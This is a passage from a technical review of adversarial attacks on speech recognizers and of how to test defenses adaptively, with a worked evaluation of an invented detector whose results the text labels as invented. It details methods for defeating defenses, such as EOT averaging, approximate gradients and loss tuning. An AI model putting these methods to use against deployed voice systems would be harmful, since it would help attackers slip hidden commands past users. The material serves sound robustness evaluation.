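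Smoothing alone held up well under exact gradients, but its randomness complicates the test. Chen and colleagues later criticized the study for not handling this randomness properly, and in their own tests, added noise was ineffective against an attacker using EOT. But unlike Joshi's system, theirs hadn't been retrained to cope with noise. Running EOT against Joshi's retrained system would settle the disagreement.

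### How far tuning can move a result

Chen's team gave their own preferred defense, feature compression, a harder test than most designers do. Feature compression groups similar frames of acoustic features and replaces each group with its average. The grouping starts from randomly chosen frames, so the result varies from run to run. The team combined it with adversarial training in a network that distinguishes 251 speakers.

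They first attacked the combined defense with 100 steps of PGD, averaging over 50 random draws at each step. It kept 85.5% accuracy, compared with 53.8% for adversarial training alone. They then tuned the attack on 1,000 of the recordings. Accuracy fell as they increased the number of draws, until it leveled off at about 275. Smaller steps also made the attack stronger. Under the best attack settings, accuracy was 60.6% for the combined defense and 47.0% for adversarial training alone.

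The defense's lead therefore shrank from about 32 points to about 14. Using fewer recordings could explain part of the change but is unlikely to explain most of it. Chen and colleagues rightly report the smaller lead in their abstract, which designers can be tempted not to do.

Simple added noise needed only about 50 draws in the same experiments, rather than 275, so no single number suits every random defense. Olivier and Raj averaged over 16 draws when they attacked their voting defense for speech recognition. That may have been enough, but confirming it would require a curve like Chen's.

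### An attack that rebuilds the speech

All these attacks add a perturbation to the waveform and penalize or limit its size. Liao, Zhang and colleagues take a different approach in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*. They use WavLM, a network trained on large amounts of speech, to convert a recording into features that describe its sounds. They alter the features and use a vocoder to turn them back into audio:

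$$x' = V(E(x) + \delta), \qquad \|\delta\| \le 0.1\,\|E(x)\|$$

Here $E$ is WavLM, $V$ is the vocoder, and $\delta$ is now a change to the features, limited to 10% of their overall size. At each of 50 steps, the attack passes gradients back through the recognizer and the vocoder and adjusts $\delta$ to make the correct transcript less likely. Two penalties discourage abrupt changes over time and extra energy at high frequencies, both of which people might hear. The attack takes about ten seconds per recording.

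The team optimized the feature attack only on an undefended copy of Whisper-small and then tested the results on defended copies. The table compares its word error rate (WER) on English speech with those of two waveform attacks made the same way. VMI-FGSM is related to PGD and is designed to transfer between models. The adversarial training column shows one of four versions, and the feature attack did about equally well against the other three.

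| Attack | No defense | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | WaveGuard | AudioPure | PVP Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7% | 6.5% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 4.8% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 15.5% | 8.4% | 45.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.8% | 30.3% | 42.0% | 55.4% | 42.4% | 78.3% |
| Feature attack | 75.4% | 71.3% | 68.4% | 57.0% | 70.9% | 78.6% |

Adversarial training and AudioPure appear to nearly solve the problem when tested only with PGD, but seem almost useless against the feature attack. Rebuilding the speech without trying to fool the recognizer gave a WER of only 6.6%, so the vocoder does not explain the errors. The defenses probably fail because they remove or resist fine noise added to speech, whereas this attack is part of the speech itself. The attack also worked when played through a loudspeaker and recorded on a phone, with a WER of 78% compared with 7% for clean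 speech.

The feature attack's advantage varied by defense. Against WaveGuard and PVP Vote, it beat VMI-FGSM by less than two points, so an older kind of attack was already enough. Hussain and colleagues built WaveGuard to detect adversarial audio, but the WER reported for it can only measure how well its transformation cleans the audio. PVP Vote is harder to identify because its name matches Pizarro's precision-varying defense, but the references are to Olivier and Raj's voting method.

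### Why this doesn't refute the defenses

Under the 2019 guidelines, a robustness claim covers only inputs within its stated budget, so only a failure there can refute it. A vocoder rebuilds the entire waveform, and the difference between the new samples and the old ones can be as large as the speech signal itself, even if the two recordings sound alike. The feature attack's outputs will therefore usually fall far outside a limit such as 0.002, the main budget in AudioPure's original test, and those that do cannot refute a claim that a model resists small changes.

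Without the rule, no claim could survive, because an attacker can always substitute a different recording. Liao and colleagues respect the distinction. They say that matching the size of changes across such different attacks makes no sense, and they instead set the strength of each attack using automatic scores of speech quality. They fairly describe their results as showing a blind spot in how researchers evaluate recognizers.

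The results still matter because users care about whether a person would notice an attack, and a limit on sample changes is only a convenient substitute for that. Ten volunteers compared 100 pairs of clean and attacked recordings and judged 86% of the pairs indistinguishable. When they transcribed the attacked speech, their WER was 5.5%. The group was small, but the test suggests that the usual limit excludes a large class of changes that people would not notice. This is relevant to a company deciding whether to rely on adversarial training, even though the original claim still stands.

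The distinction is a weaker defense for systems whose claims concern what people can hear. Olivier and Raj wrote in their abstract that their strongest defense resists all attacks that use inaudible noise. An attack that listeners can't detect is a reasonable test of a claim that broad, however much it changes individual samples. The claims for Dompteur and for Pizarro's hybrid detectors are narrower, because they rest on attacks that make the system transcribe a chosen phrase. Testing those claims would require a targeted version of the feature attack, which the paper doesn't include.

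Liao and colleagues also never optimized their attack against any of the defenses. An attacker who passed gradients through AudioPure as well as the vocoder should do at least as well as the 70.9% in the table. AudioPure's original claim about small changes still needs a more conventional test, with an adaptive attack that stays within the stated budget and targets full sentences instead of single digits.

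## Comparisons across recognizers, shared tools and literature reviews

The choice of recognizer can change a test result as much as the choice of attack. In their 2022 comparison, Olivier and Raj ran the same attacks on seven undefended recognizers, all trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings.

### Seven recognizers under the same attacks

Two of the seven are encoder-decoders, like Lingvo. One is built from LSTMs, recurrent networks that process the sound in order, and the other from Transformers, which relate all parts of a recording to each other at once. Olivier and Raj also tested each encoder on its own, with CTC decoding. The last three are versions of wav2vec 2.0, which is trained first on speech without transcripts (self-supervised pretraining) and then on transcribed speech.

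The table gives the results of Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack, run for 5,000 steps on 100 recordings.

| Recognizer | WER on clean speech | Successful attacks | WER against the target | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 5.0% | 66% | 17.0% | 14 dB |
| LSTM encoder | 6.2% | 91% | 4.6% | 23 dB |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 4.1% | 100% | 0% | 37 dB |
| Transformer encoder | 5.9% | 100% | 0% | 40 dB |
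| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours of transcripts | 6.3% | 100% | 0% | 35 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 3.5% | 100% | 0% | 35 dB |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, 960 hours | 2.9% | 100% | 0% | 32 dB |

Judging by this table, LSTMs are much harder to attack than Transformers, but Transformers held up better under untargeted PGD. Using only one of the two attacks would have led to the wrong general conclusion.

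Olivier and Raj cannot fully explain the reversal, but they suspect that gradient masking makes the encoder-decoders look stronger under PGD than the encoders alone, because greater network depth can obscure gradients. Carlini and Wagner's attack handles such problems better, and it succeeded every time against the Transformer encoder-decoder. Olivier and Raj recommend testing new attacks on several models and new models with several attacks.

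The attack's failures on the LSTMs probably reflect its settings more than any real robustness. Olivier and Raj used the same settings for every recognizer, which is consistent but leaves the attack untuned for each one. Carlini and Wagner had earlier forced every target phrase on DeepSpeech, which is also recurrent, and Qin and colleagues did the same on Lingvo, which is also an encoder-decoder. If the same attack were rerun with a useless defense in front of this LSTM encoder-decoder, the defense would appear to stop a third of the attempts.

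Results also depend on the recordings used. The Kenansville attack, which deletes the weakest frequency components of the speech, barely raised error rates on LibriSpeech until the distortion was easy to hear. Its designers had reported that it was much more effective on other recordings. Olivier and Raj think the attack may work best on audio that is already hard for recognizers to transcribe.

### Why attacks and defenses differ from those for images

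Abdullah and colleagues argue that neither attacks nor defenses can simply be carried over from images to speech. They cite the problems of optimizing over a whole sequence, decoding, and feature extraction. Image classifiers usually work on raw pixels, without a hand-designed feature extraction step. An attacker can exploit this step in a speech recognizer without knowing anything about the network behind it. For example, a mangled voice command can sound like noise to a person but produce nearly the same acoustic features as the clear command. Such attacks take seconds and need at most about 15 queries.

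Adversarial training is unlikely to help here, because the network receives almost the same input from both recordings and can't tell them apart. A standard perturbation budget would also exclude the attack, since the mangled waveform is very different from the clean one. An evaluator using the usual image threat model could complete every item on the image checklist without considering this attack.

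Some of these differences have shrunk since 2020. Recognizers such as wav2vec 2.0 learn features from the raw waveform, and a Transformer has no recurrent chain through which gradients can vanish. That may be why Carlini and Wagner's attack did so well on the five newer recognizers in the table, though one comparison can't establish the cause.

Abdullah and colleagues also advised researchers to concentrate on defending against attacks that already work in black-box settings. Outsiders rarely have the parameters of a commercial recognizer, and in their experiments adversarial examples made on one recognizer hardly ever worked on another. If they were right, testing a speech defense with the strongest white-box attack would measure its robustness to a threat that few real systems face. This argument depends on whether attacks really fail to transfer between recognizers.

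### Do attacks transfer between recognizers?

Abdullah and colleagues trained nine copies of DeepSpeech that differed only in the random seed, and then nine more with the same seed. They took 98 recordings that every model transcribed correctly and used Carlini and Wagner's attack to make 17,243 adversarial examples targeting 11 phrases, such as "open the door". None of the examples produced the target phrase on another copy, and the phrase was never among the ten most likely transcripts. They then made 239,968 examples with PGD, and none of those worked on another copy either.

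Adversarial examples didn't transfer even between the copies with identical seeds. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to small random differences in how graphics processors run the training.

They found that some examples transferred when the target was nearly what the speaker had said. When the target was the recognizer's second-choice transcript, 6.5% of the quieter examples and 40% of the louder ones transferred. When it was the third choice, 3% and 31% did.

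In *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) disputed a competing survey's conclusion. (This Chen is not the one who led the speaker recognition tests.) They suspected that the failed examples were too closely fitted to one model, so they ran the same basic attack on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 but made the examples withstand random noise and filtering. Five of their ten target phrases transferred to a Microsoft speech service. For "where is my car", 120 of 141 examples worked on Microsoft's API, and 140 worked on each of two later versions of DeepSpeech.

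These counts are less impressive than they look. For each phrase, Chen and colleagues started from a two-second clip of a song and saved the result after every ten steps of the attack. The 141 examples therefore seem to be snapshots of a single run, closer to one success than to 141. The noise was also loud, with signal-to-noise ratios between about 4 and 12 dB, and an example counted as a success if the phrase appeared among the top five or ten transcripts. This lenient scoring can't explain the whole disagreement, because Abdullah and colleagues also checked the top ten. The experiment shows that targeted transfer is possible with enough noise, but not how often it happens.

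Better evidence came from self-supervised recognizers. Olivier and Raj found that Carlini and Wagner's attack transferred in part between two versions of wav2vec 2.0 that shared the same pretraining. The transcripts missed the target by 48% in one direction and 61% in the other, compared with 86% or more between the LSTM and Transformer recognizers. They also attacked the pretrained network before anyone had taught it to transcribe. Their attack looks for the perturbation that moves the network's internal representation $c$ of the recording as far as possible:

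$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \|c(x+\delta) - c(x)\|_2^2$$

This attack needs no transcript and no access to the finished recognizer. At 20 dB, it raised the WER to 82% and 96% on the two recognizers built from that network, but to no more than about 23% on any other.

Abdullah then joined them for a larger study. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, made 85 adversarial examples by minimizing the combined loss of two public recognizers, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. They ran 10,000 steps and kept whichever perturbation worked best on a third recognizer, so that the attack would not fit the first two too closely. They then tried the same examples on twelve others, with noise 30 dB below the speech:

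| Recognizers attacked | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Six, pretrained on the same kind of data as the attacked models | 50% to 81% | 100% |
| Two, pretrained on other or additional data | 20% to 22% | 100% |
| Four, without self-supervised pretraining | 6% to 8% | 63% to 91% |

Targeted success here is 100% minus the WER against the attacker's phrase. A score of 81% means that the transcripts matched about four-fifths of the attacker's phrase on average, not that 81% of the recordings produced the exact phrase. The success rates would probably be lower under Carlini and Wagner's stricter rule.

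To find the cause, Olivier and colleagues compared wav2vec 2.0 models with and without pretraining. Attacks transferred partly between pretrained models, but little between pretrained models and those trained from scratch. Pretraining alone wasn't enough, since attacks built on models that had learned from only one or ten hours of transcribed speech transferred poorly. Olivier and colleagues suggest that a targeted attack transfers only if two recognizers rely on many of the same features, and that pretraining encourages this.

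The two sets of results are compatible. Abdullah's copies of DeepSpeech were all trained from scratch, and his team noted that attacks might still transfer between a pretrained model and a version fine-tuned from it. That possibility had become important by 2022, when many leading recognizers used pretraining. Nafez and colleagues later found strong untargeted transfer from public recognizers to private versions of them. Keeping a model's parameters secret is therefore a much weaker reason to skip white-box tests than it seemed in 2020, at least when the model is derived from a public one.

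The combined loss is also relevant to MVP-EARS, a detector by Zeng and colleagues, who had described no attack on two recognizers at once. Olivier and colleagues' examples scored 88% and 87% on the two recognizers they attacked together, so a single quiet perturbation can make two separately trained recognizers output much the same wrong sentence. This result does not show whether one can do so on the older recognizers in MVP-EARS.

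Weak transfer creates a problem for the transfer test in the 2019 guidelines. In Abdullah's experiment, a freshly trained DeepSpeech with no defense resisted every unrelated target phrase. A defense that retrains the recognizer, as Dompteur does, might pass a targeted transfer test for the same reason. The test needs a control, such as an undefended recognizer retrained in the same way, and only an improvement over that control would be evidence for the defense.

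### Shared tools for testing

Olivier and Raj released their attacks as a package built on SpeechBrain, an open speech toolkit. It includes PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, Qin's psychoacoustic attack, the genetic attack, the Kenansville attack and the attack on pretrained networks. Evaluators can use the package instead of rewriting standard attacks, a step where Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the temporal dependency test had gone wrong. Evaluators still have to work out what a particular defense requires, such as a substitute gradient or a different loss.

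*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) is a broader benchmark. It measures how much a recognizer's WER rises under 114 perturbations, mostly ordinary problems such as background noise, echo, filtering and changes of speed. It also uses recordings of accented speech, meetings and dinner parties. Two of its tests are adversarial. One applies untargeted PGD to each recording, and the other computes a single noise meant to garble many recordings. Both use signal-to-noise ratios from 10 to 40 dB.

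The benchmark has to compute these attacks separately for each recognizer, so Shah and colleagues publish the attack code but leave the attacked recordings out of their public dataset. This is better than using a fixed set of adversarial examples, which would mostly measure how well attacks transfer between recognizers. But the attacks aren't adapted to specific defenses, so a recognizer that masks its gradients could look almost immune.

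The benchmark also has a different purpose from the image guidelines. Shah and colleagues report that Whisper was the most robust recognizer on average. An average over many kinds of noise helps someone choose software for a call center, but a recognizer with a good average could still fail completely under attack.

Hugging Face's Open ASR Leaderboard, which Shah and colleagues discuss, ranks recognizers on several collections of natural speech but includes no attacks. None of these three tools both ranks defended recognizers and accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders, as RobustBench does for images.

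A closer example comes from speaker recognition, where the results table in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* marks in red every case where the adaptive attack was no stronger than the non-adaptive one. Readers can quickly see which good scores might come from a faulty attack. A speech recognition benchmark could copy this convention with almost no extra work.

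### What the literature reviews record

Tramèr and colleagues estimated the share of image defenses that had been tested with adaptive attacks, but neither of the two surveys of speech attacks gives a comparable figure for speech defenses.

The closest comparison is a table by Abdullah and colleagues, which lists five defenses and the type of attacker each one can resist. They give three a question mark because the original papers contain no information on this. They mark one as effective against adaptive attackers and one, the temporal dependency detector, as effective only against non-adaptive ones. But four of the five try to tell a live speaker from a loudspeaker, which is a different task from resisting adversarial examples, so the table can't support an estimate for speech recognition defenses.

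Chen and colleagues list 30 defenses, sorted by where they operate. Ten check whether a sound comes from a person or a loudspeaker, 15 process or inspect the audio before it reaches the recognizer, and five change the recognizer itself. The knowledge column in their table records what the defender needs to know about the recognizer, not what the attacker knows about the defense. They warn that the 15 defenses that process or inspect audio may fail against an adaptive attacker, but don't say which had been tested against one.

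The same survey's discussion of gradient masking suggests that lessons from image research had not fully reached speech researchers. It describes gradient masking as a popular image defense that nobody had yet explored for audio, and advises researchers to make training more efficient before adopting it. Chen and colleagues mean training a model to respond less to small changes, which has some value in principle. But image researchers had been warning for three years that masked gradients often give a false impression of robustness, and the discussion does not mention this.

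Later reviews organize the field around other questions. *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2022) focuses on uses such as medicine and rescue work, where an attacker might turn a patient's call for help into a message that all is well. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) rates defenses by installation cost, usability and security. These criteria are sensible for a buyer, but the security ratings depend on how reliably the defenses were tested.

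Any percentage for the whole field would be a guess until someone reads every paper on a speech defense and records what its designers attacked and how.

### Twelve defenses and six checklist items

The table below compares twelve speech defenses on six items from the image guidelines. The selection favors well-known defenses and those with adaptive tests, so the proportion of rows with "Yes" can't be used to estimate the proportion across the field. The first four items cover the designers' own tests, and the last covers tests by other people. A second kind of attack is one with a different goal or method from the first, such as an untargeted attack alongside a targeted one. A question mark means the answer is unclear.

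| Defense | Adaptive attack | Gradients through the whole defense | Distortion curve or minimum | Second kind of attack | Public code | Outside re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise flooding, 2018 | No | No | No | No | ? | Non-adaptive |
| MVP-EARS, 2018 | No, only simulated scores | No | No | Non-adaptive only | ? | Non-adaptive |
| Temporal dependency, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Minimum | Not on full sentences | Not the attack | Adaptive, and broke it |
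| WaveGuard, 2021 | Yes | Yes, some with stand-ins | Three budgets | Non-adaptive only | Yes | Non-adaptive |
| Dompteur, 2021 | Yes | Yes, but zero where the filter deletes sound | Quietest of four runs | Psychoacoustic | ? | None known |
| Random noise with word voting, 2021 | Yes | Stand-in for the filter | Both | Yes | ? | Non-adaptive |
| Denoiser trained on adaptive attacks, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Two budgets | No | ? | By a rival team, on spoken digits |
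| AudioPure, 2023 (spoken digits only) | Yes | Yes | Several budgets | Yes | ? | Non-adaptive, on sentences |
| DistriBlock, 2023 | Yes | Not the second check | ? | ? | ? | Adaptive, but by a team with two of its designers |
| Kühne's diffusion purifier, 2024 | No | No | No | No | ? | Non-adaptive |
| Precision-varying detector, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Minimum, after 1,000 steps | Non-adaptive only | ? | None known |
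| TransferBreaker, 2026 | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | ? | None known |

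## What a strongest-attack test of a speech recognizer needs

Every defense in that table has at least one gap or question mark. To see what a complete test involves, suppose a company builds a detector called SpeedCheck for an app that transcribes voice messages and carries out any commands in them. (The detector and all its results are invented.) SpeedCheck replays each message at a random speed between 90% and 110% of normal, rounds the audio samples to multiples of 256, and transcribes the result. It raises an alarm if this transcript differs too much from that of the original message. In a first test, it caught 97 of 100 adversarial examples that were made without SpeedCheck in mind.

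### Defining a successful attack

An attacker might want the recognizer to output a chosen phrase, make mistakes, or output nothing. Tramèr and colleagues tested the temporal dependency detector only with attacks that aim for a chosen phrase. They call untargeted attacks on speech, which aim for any wrong transcript, uninteresting because these typically cause misspellings. Olivier and Raj do use untargeted attacks, as a form of denial of service.

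The right choice depends on the product. A misspelling won't make a voice assistant unlock a door, but a missing "not" in a medical record could harm a patient. An evaluator can exclude trivial errors by setting a minimum WER or counting only changes to names, numbers and negations.

Silence is an attack goal that is easy to overlook. Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech output nothing with perturbations more than 45 dB quieter than the speech, compared with an average of 31 dB for a chosen phrase, so silence took about a fifth of the amplitude. This goal is especially relevant to detectors that compare two transcripts, because two empty transcripts match.

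The length of the target phrase also affects how much distortion an attack needs. In Carlini and Wagner's attack, each extra character added about 0.1 dB, and targeting 50 characters per second, the most DeepSpeech can output, raised the average perturbation to −18 dB. A designer could therefore make a defense look strong by pairing long targets with short recordings. Qin and colleagues chose targets about as long as the original sentences.

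SpeedCheck's designers claim that nobody can get a command past it, so the main test uses "send the code" as the target phrase. To succeed, an attack must make the app transcribe that phrase exactly without raising an alarm. Because the speed is random, the evaluator runs each attacked message through SpeedCheck 20 times, with new speeds each time, and counts the message as broken if at least half of the runs raise no alarm.

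### How much the recording may change

A limit on the largest change to any sample is the easiest to enforce, but measuring perturbations this way can give very different results from other measures. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (2019) lists two perturbations that each make a sound classifier label a recording of a drill as a gunshot. Their signal-to-noise ratios are almost the same, 27.0 and 28.0 dB, but one has a peak level 18.4 dB below the recording's and the other 29.3 dB below.

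Such measures are also poor predictors of what people hear. For *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) had 200 volunteers rate how similar 18,000 altered music clips sounded to the originals. They calculated rank correlations, where 1 means a measure puts the clips in the same order as the listeners and 0 means no relationship. The signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.18. The best existing measure reached 0.44, on a second set of judgments in which listeners chose the closer of two clips. The signal-to-noise ratio may do better on real speech attacks, because the study used simulated perturbations of music, and some of these changed the pitch or speed, which alters nearly every sample without adding noise.

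Hearing-threshold models are closer to what an evaluator wants to measure. The penalty in Qin's psychoacoustic attack is

$$\ell_\theta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\{p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\, 0\}$$

Here $p_\delta(k)$ is the perturbation's level at frequency $k$ in decibels, and $\theta_x(k)$ is the level below which the recording $x$ should mask it. A value of zero means the whole perturbation should be inaudible, if the model of hearing is right.

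Only listeners can confirm that, and their answers depend on the question. Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online and gave each of them one of three tests:

| Question | Unaltered recordings | Qin's attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this recording have any background noise? | 19% yes | 23% yes | 66% yes |
| Which of these two is the original? | 50% expected from guessing | 66% correct | 82% correct |
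| Are these two identical? | 85% yes | 76% yes | 24% yes |

Qin's attack is statistically indistinguishable from clean speech on the first question, but on the second, where people have the original to compare, they can often pick it out. Listeners' answers also depend on the other recordings in the test. When Qin's team repeated the first test with much noisier attacks, listeners reported noise in only 6% of the unaltered recordings, down from 19%.

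Listeners can also hear noise in a clip without hearing the hidden command. In *SirenAttack* (2019), listeners recognized the original word in 92% of attacked clips and 93.5% of clean ones, but 38.5% of participants found the attacked clips a little noisy. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) gave listeners eight phrases and asked which one was hidden in the sound. For five of the six examples, one or two of 25 people chose correctly, fewer than the roughly three expected from guessing.

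*On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that online listening tests can't establish that an attack is inaudible, because researchers control neither the participants' hearing nor their equipment. It used one only for the weaker claim that its recordings sounded plausible. In a test by Schönherr and colleagues, listeners wore headphones in a soundproof room and normally rated the original above the attacked version.

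Automatic quality scores are cheaper, but *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) shows that attackers can manipulate them too. So an evaluator shouldn't use the same score both to guide the attack and to judge how the resulting audio sounds.

For SpeedCheck, the evaluator keeps the change to the audio within 300 on the 16-bit scale, so that others can compare results, and reports the signal-to-noise ratio. People who receive a voice message have no original to compare it with, so in the listening test the evaluator plays one message at a time. The evaluator asks listeners whether anything sounds wrong and then asks them for a transcript, two of the five kinds of question in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023).

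### When to play the attack through air

If an attacker can reach the recognizer only by playing sound aloud, as with a home voice assistant, the test needs to play the attack through a loudspeaker and record it with a microphone. SpeedCheck receives files, so its test can skip this step.

Attacks are harder over the air, where Carlini and Wagner's examples stopped working. In Qin's simulated rooms, neither those attacks nor Qin's own quiet ones produced the target phrase. Qin's team then used EOT, drawing a random simulated room at each step of the attack, and the success rate rose to 63% in 100 rooms that the attack had not used. With psychoacoustic hiding, the success rate was about 50%, and listeners heard noise in 83% of those recordings. Qin's team did not get these attacks to work fully in real rooms, although others have since succeeded with different attacks.

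A playback test needs two controls. The tester should play the attacked recordings with the defense switched off, because an attack that fails because of the room's acoustics can't test the defense, and should also play ordinary speech. In Qin's simulated rooms, the recognizer transcribed 31% of ordinary sentences perfectly, compared with 59% without the simulation, so an attack with a 63% success rate did better than the recognizer did on ordinary speech. Even for a voice assistant, a test with audio files should come first, since it takes less work and its failures are easier to diagnose.

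### Gradients and decoding

The attack needs gradients that run from the loss back through the recognizer, the acoustic features and the defense to the audio samples. If one step has no useful gradient, such as the quantizer in a neural codec, the evaluator should use an approximate gradient for that step only. In SpeedCheck, the speed change has an exact gradient, so only the rounding needs an approximation. If an evaluator treated both together as the identity function, the attack would apply its corrections to the wrong part of the recording, because at 105% speed a sound three seconds into the message arrives 0.14 seconds early.

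Even with perfect gradients, a low loss doesn't guarantee the right transcript. Whisper writes a transcript piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it. The usual loss scores each piece as if the recognizer had written all the earlier ones correctly, which is called teacher forcing. In use, the recognizer continues from its own output, mistakes included. Prescott and colleagues used the teacher-forcing loss to attack Whisper.

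Suppose the target has ten pieces. One perturbation gives the fourth piece a probability of 30%, a wrong piece in that position 60%, and each of the other nine target pieces 99%. The loss is $-9\ln 0.99 - \ln 0.3 \approx 1.29$. Another perturbation gives each of the ten pieces 85%, for a loss of about 1.63. The first has the lower loss, but a greedy decoder will choose the wrong fourth piece and continue from there. With the second perturbation, the decoder will output the target exactly.

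CTC loss has a related problem. In one example that Carlini and Wagner plotted, the target phrase appeared once the loss fell below 10, when its probability was still only about 1 in 22,000. Lowering the loss further makes correct characters more certain, which uses up distortion for no benefit. They therefore also tried a loss that stops rewarding a character once it is in the lead:

$$\ell = \max\Big\{\max_{c' \neq c} y_{c'} - y_c,\; 0\Big\}$$

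Here $y_c$ is the network's score for the wanted character in a frame, and $y_{c'}$ the score for any other character. (Their paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which contradicts its own explanation.) The new loss lowered the average perturbation from −31 dB to −38 dB, but it guaranteed the target phrase only with greedy decoding. With beam search, the transcripts often came close to the target without matching it.

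An attack tuned for the wrong decoder can make a defense seem more effective than it is. *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018) switched DeepSpeech to greedy decoding, although the recognizer typically uses a beam search that follows 500 alignments. A test of a defense should use the product's decoder. The evaluator should first confirm that the attack succeeds on every recording with that decoder when no defense is in place.

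### A loss that is low only when the attack works

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. For SpeedCheck, a natural choice is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 300} \; \lambda_1\, \ell(x+\delta,\, t) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_2}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \ell\big(h_{r_k}(x+\delta),\, t\big)$$

where $t$ is "send the code", $h_r$ is SpeedCheck's processing at speed $r$, and $\ell$ is the recognizer's loss on the target. As with the precision-varying detector, the attack doesn't need a gradient for the comparison between transcripts, because making both equal $t$ leaves nothing to detect.

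The two losses have separate weights because the first transcript must match the target exactly, while the second only has to stay within the alarm threshold. If the weights are wrong, plotting the losses separately will show one close to zero and the other no longer falling.

An inconsistent loss can still break a weak defense. EMPIR, a mixed-precision defense for image classifiers, takes a majority vote of three networks. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it using the average of the networks' probabilities. They knew this could waste effort on fooling the third network when fooling two was enough, but the attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5%. If it had failed, the loss would have been an obvious possible cause.

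### Random draws, steps and restarts

The evaluator next handles SpeedCheck's random speeds, first fixing the speed at 105%, as Carlini and colleagues advise. A careless attack that treats the whole transformation as the identity function then breaks only 6 of 100 messages. Randomness can't be the reason for the low success rate, so the evaluator looks for a fault in the attack and finds the misaligned gradient. With the exact gradient for the speed change, the attack breaks 93 messages.

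With random speeds restored, the attack should average gradients within each step instead of averaging finished perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues found that the designers of Mixup Inference, a defense that blends each image with randomly chosen others, had averaged finished perturbations in their adaptive attack. That attack left accuracy at about 57%. Passing gradients through the blending at every step reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same model without the defense.

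The evaluator now strengthens the attack on SpeedCheck one change at a time:

| Attack on SpeedCheck | Messages broken, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ignoring SpeedCheck | 3 |
| Both losses, whole transformation treated as the identity, 1 draw, 1,000 steps | 5 |
| Exact gradient for the speed change | 24 |
| 16 random speeds per step | 51 |
| 64 random speeds per step | 62 |
| Second loss weighted three times as heavily | 71 |
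| 4,000 steps | 84 |
| Three random starting points | 88 |

Using 128 speeds or 8,000 steps breaks at most one more message, so the attack has probably converged. A designer who stopped testing after the second row would have reported that SpeedCheck stops 95% of adaptive attacks.

Tuning an attack can greatly reduce a defense's measured accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues attacked an image defense that trains several networks to make different mistakes. Tripling the step size cut the defense's accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 50 then reduced it to 20%, and using 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times on each image lowered accuracy to 7%.

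Speech attacks may need many more steps. Carlini and Wagner allowed 5,000 steps to alter speech and 20,000 to make the recognizer transcribe classical music as a sentence. Carlini and colleagues also cite evidence that ten or more random starting points are effective for images, but the value of using several for speech is less clear. Prescott and colleagues tried only one random starting point per recording.

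### Checking the attack by other means

The usual check for masked gradients is a gradient-free attack. If that attack fails to make a speech recognizer output a whole target sentence, the failure is only weak evidence against masking, because the attack may not work on targets that long. *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* used only two-word targets.

An easier search may be more useful. For SpeedCheck, the evaluator takes the gradient attack's best attempts at the 12 messages it failed to break and makes small random changes to them, keeping any that bring the two transcripts closer together. This breaks one more message, for a total of 89. If it had broken eight, the evaluator would need to recheck the gradients. In the transfer test, the three messages broken by the attack that ignores SpeedCheck are also among the 89, as they should be.

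Random noise is a useful control that takes little compute. At a budget of 0.02, Prescott and colleagues found that uniform noise raised Whisper's WER from 5.3% to only 6.1%, while PGD raised it to 95.5%. An automatic quality measure rated the two sets of recordings about equally poor, so the damage came from the attack's design. When the defense is a detector, the same control measures how often it flags harmless noisy speech.

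The number of successes should also rise with the budget:

| Largest change allowed, 16-bit scale | 100 | 200 | 300 | 600 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages broken, of 100 | 31 | 64 | 89 | 99 | 100 |

The attack breaks half of the messages at a distortion of about 160. If the same attack needs only 60 without SpeedCheck, the defense forces attackers to raise the noise by about 8.5 dB. That increase is a more useful summary than "89% broken", which depends on the distortion limit of 300.

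If the curve stops short of 100%, the attack is at fault, because a recording of someone saying "send the code" would get past SpeedCheck. The evaluator can start the attack from that recording. Against the image defense made of several networks, Tramèr's team used a final attack that starts from an image the model already gets wrong and moves it toward the original while keeping the label wrong, which brought accuracy down to 0%. A speech version would move the spoken command toward the voice message. It would succeed from the start, though the final audio might be heavily distorted.

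### Reporting and sample size

SpeedCheck's results should list, for every message, the smallest distortion that any attack needed to break it. Readers can then combine attacks correctly and see whether the same few messages always survive. For a randomized defense, the evaluator must choose the best perturbation using one set of random draws and score it using another. Otherwise, with enough attempts, some perturbations will appear to work by luck.

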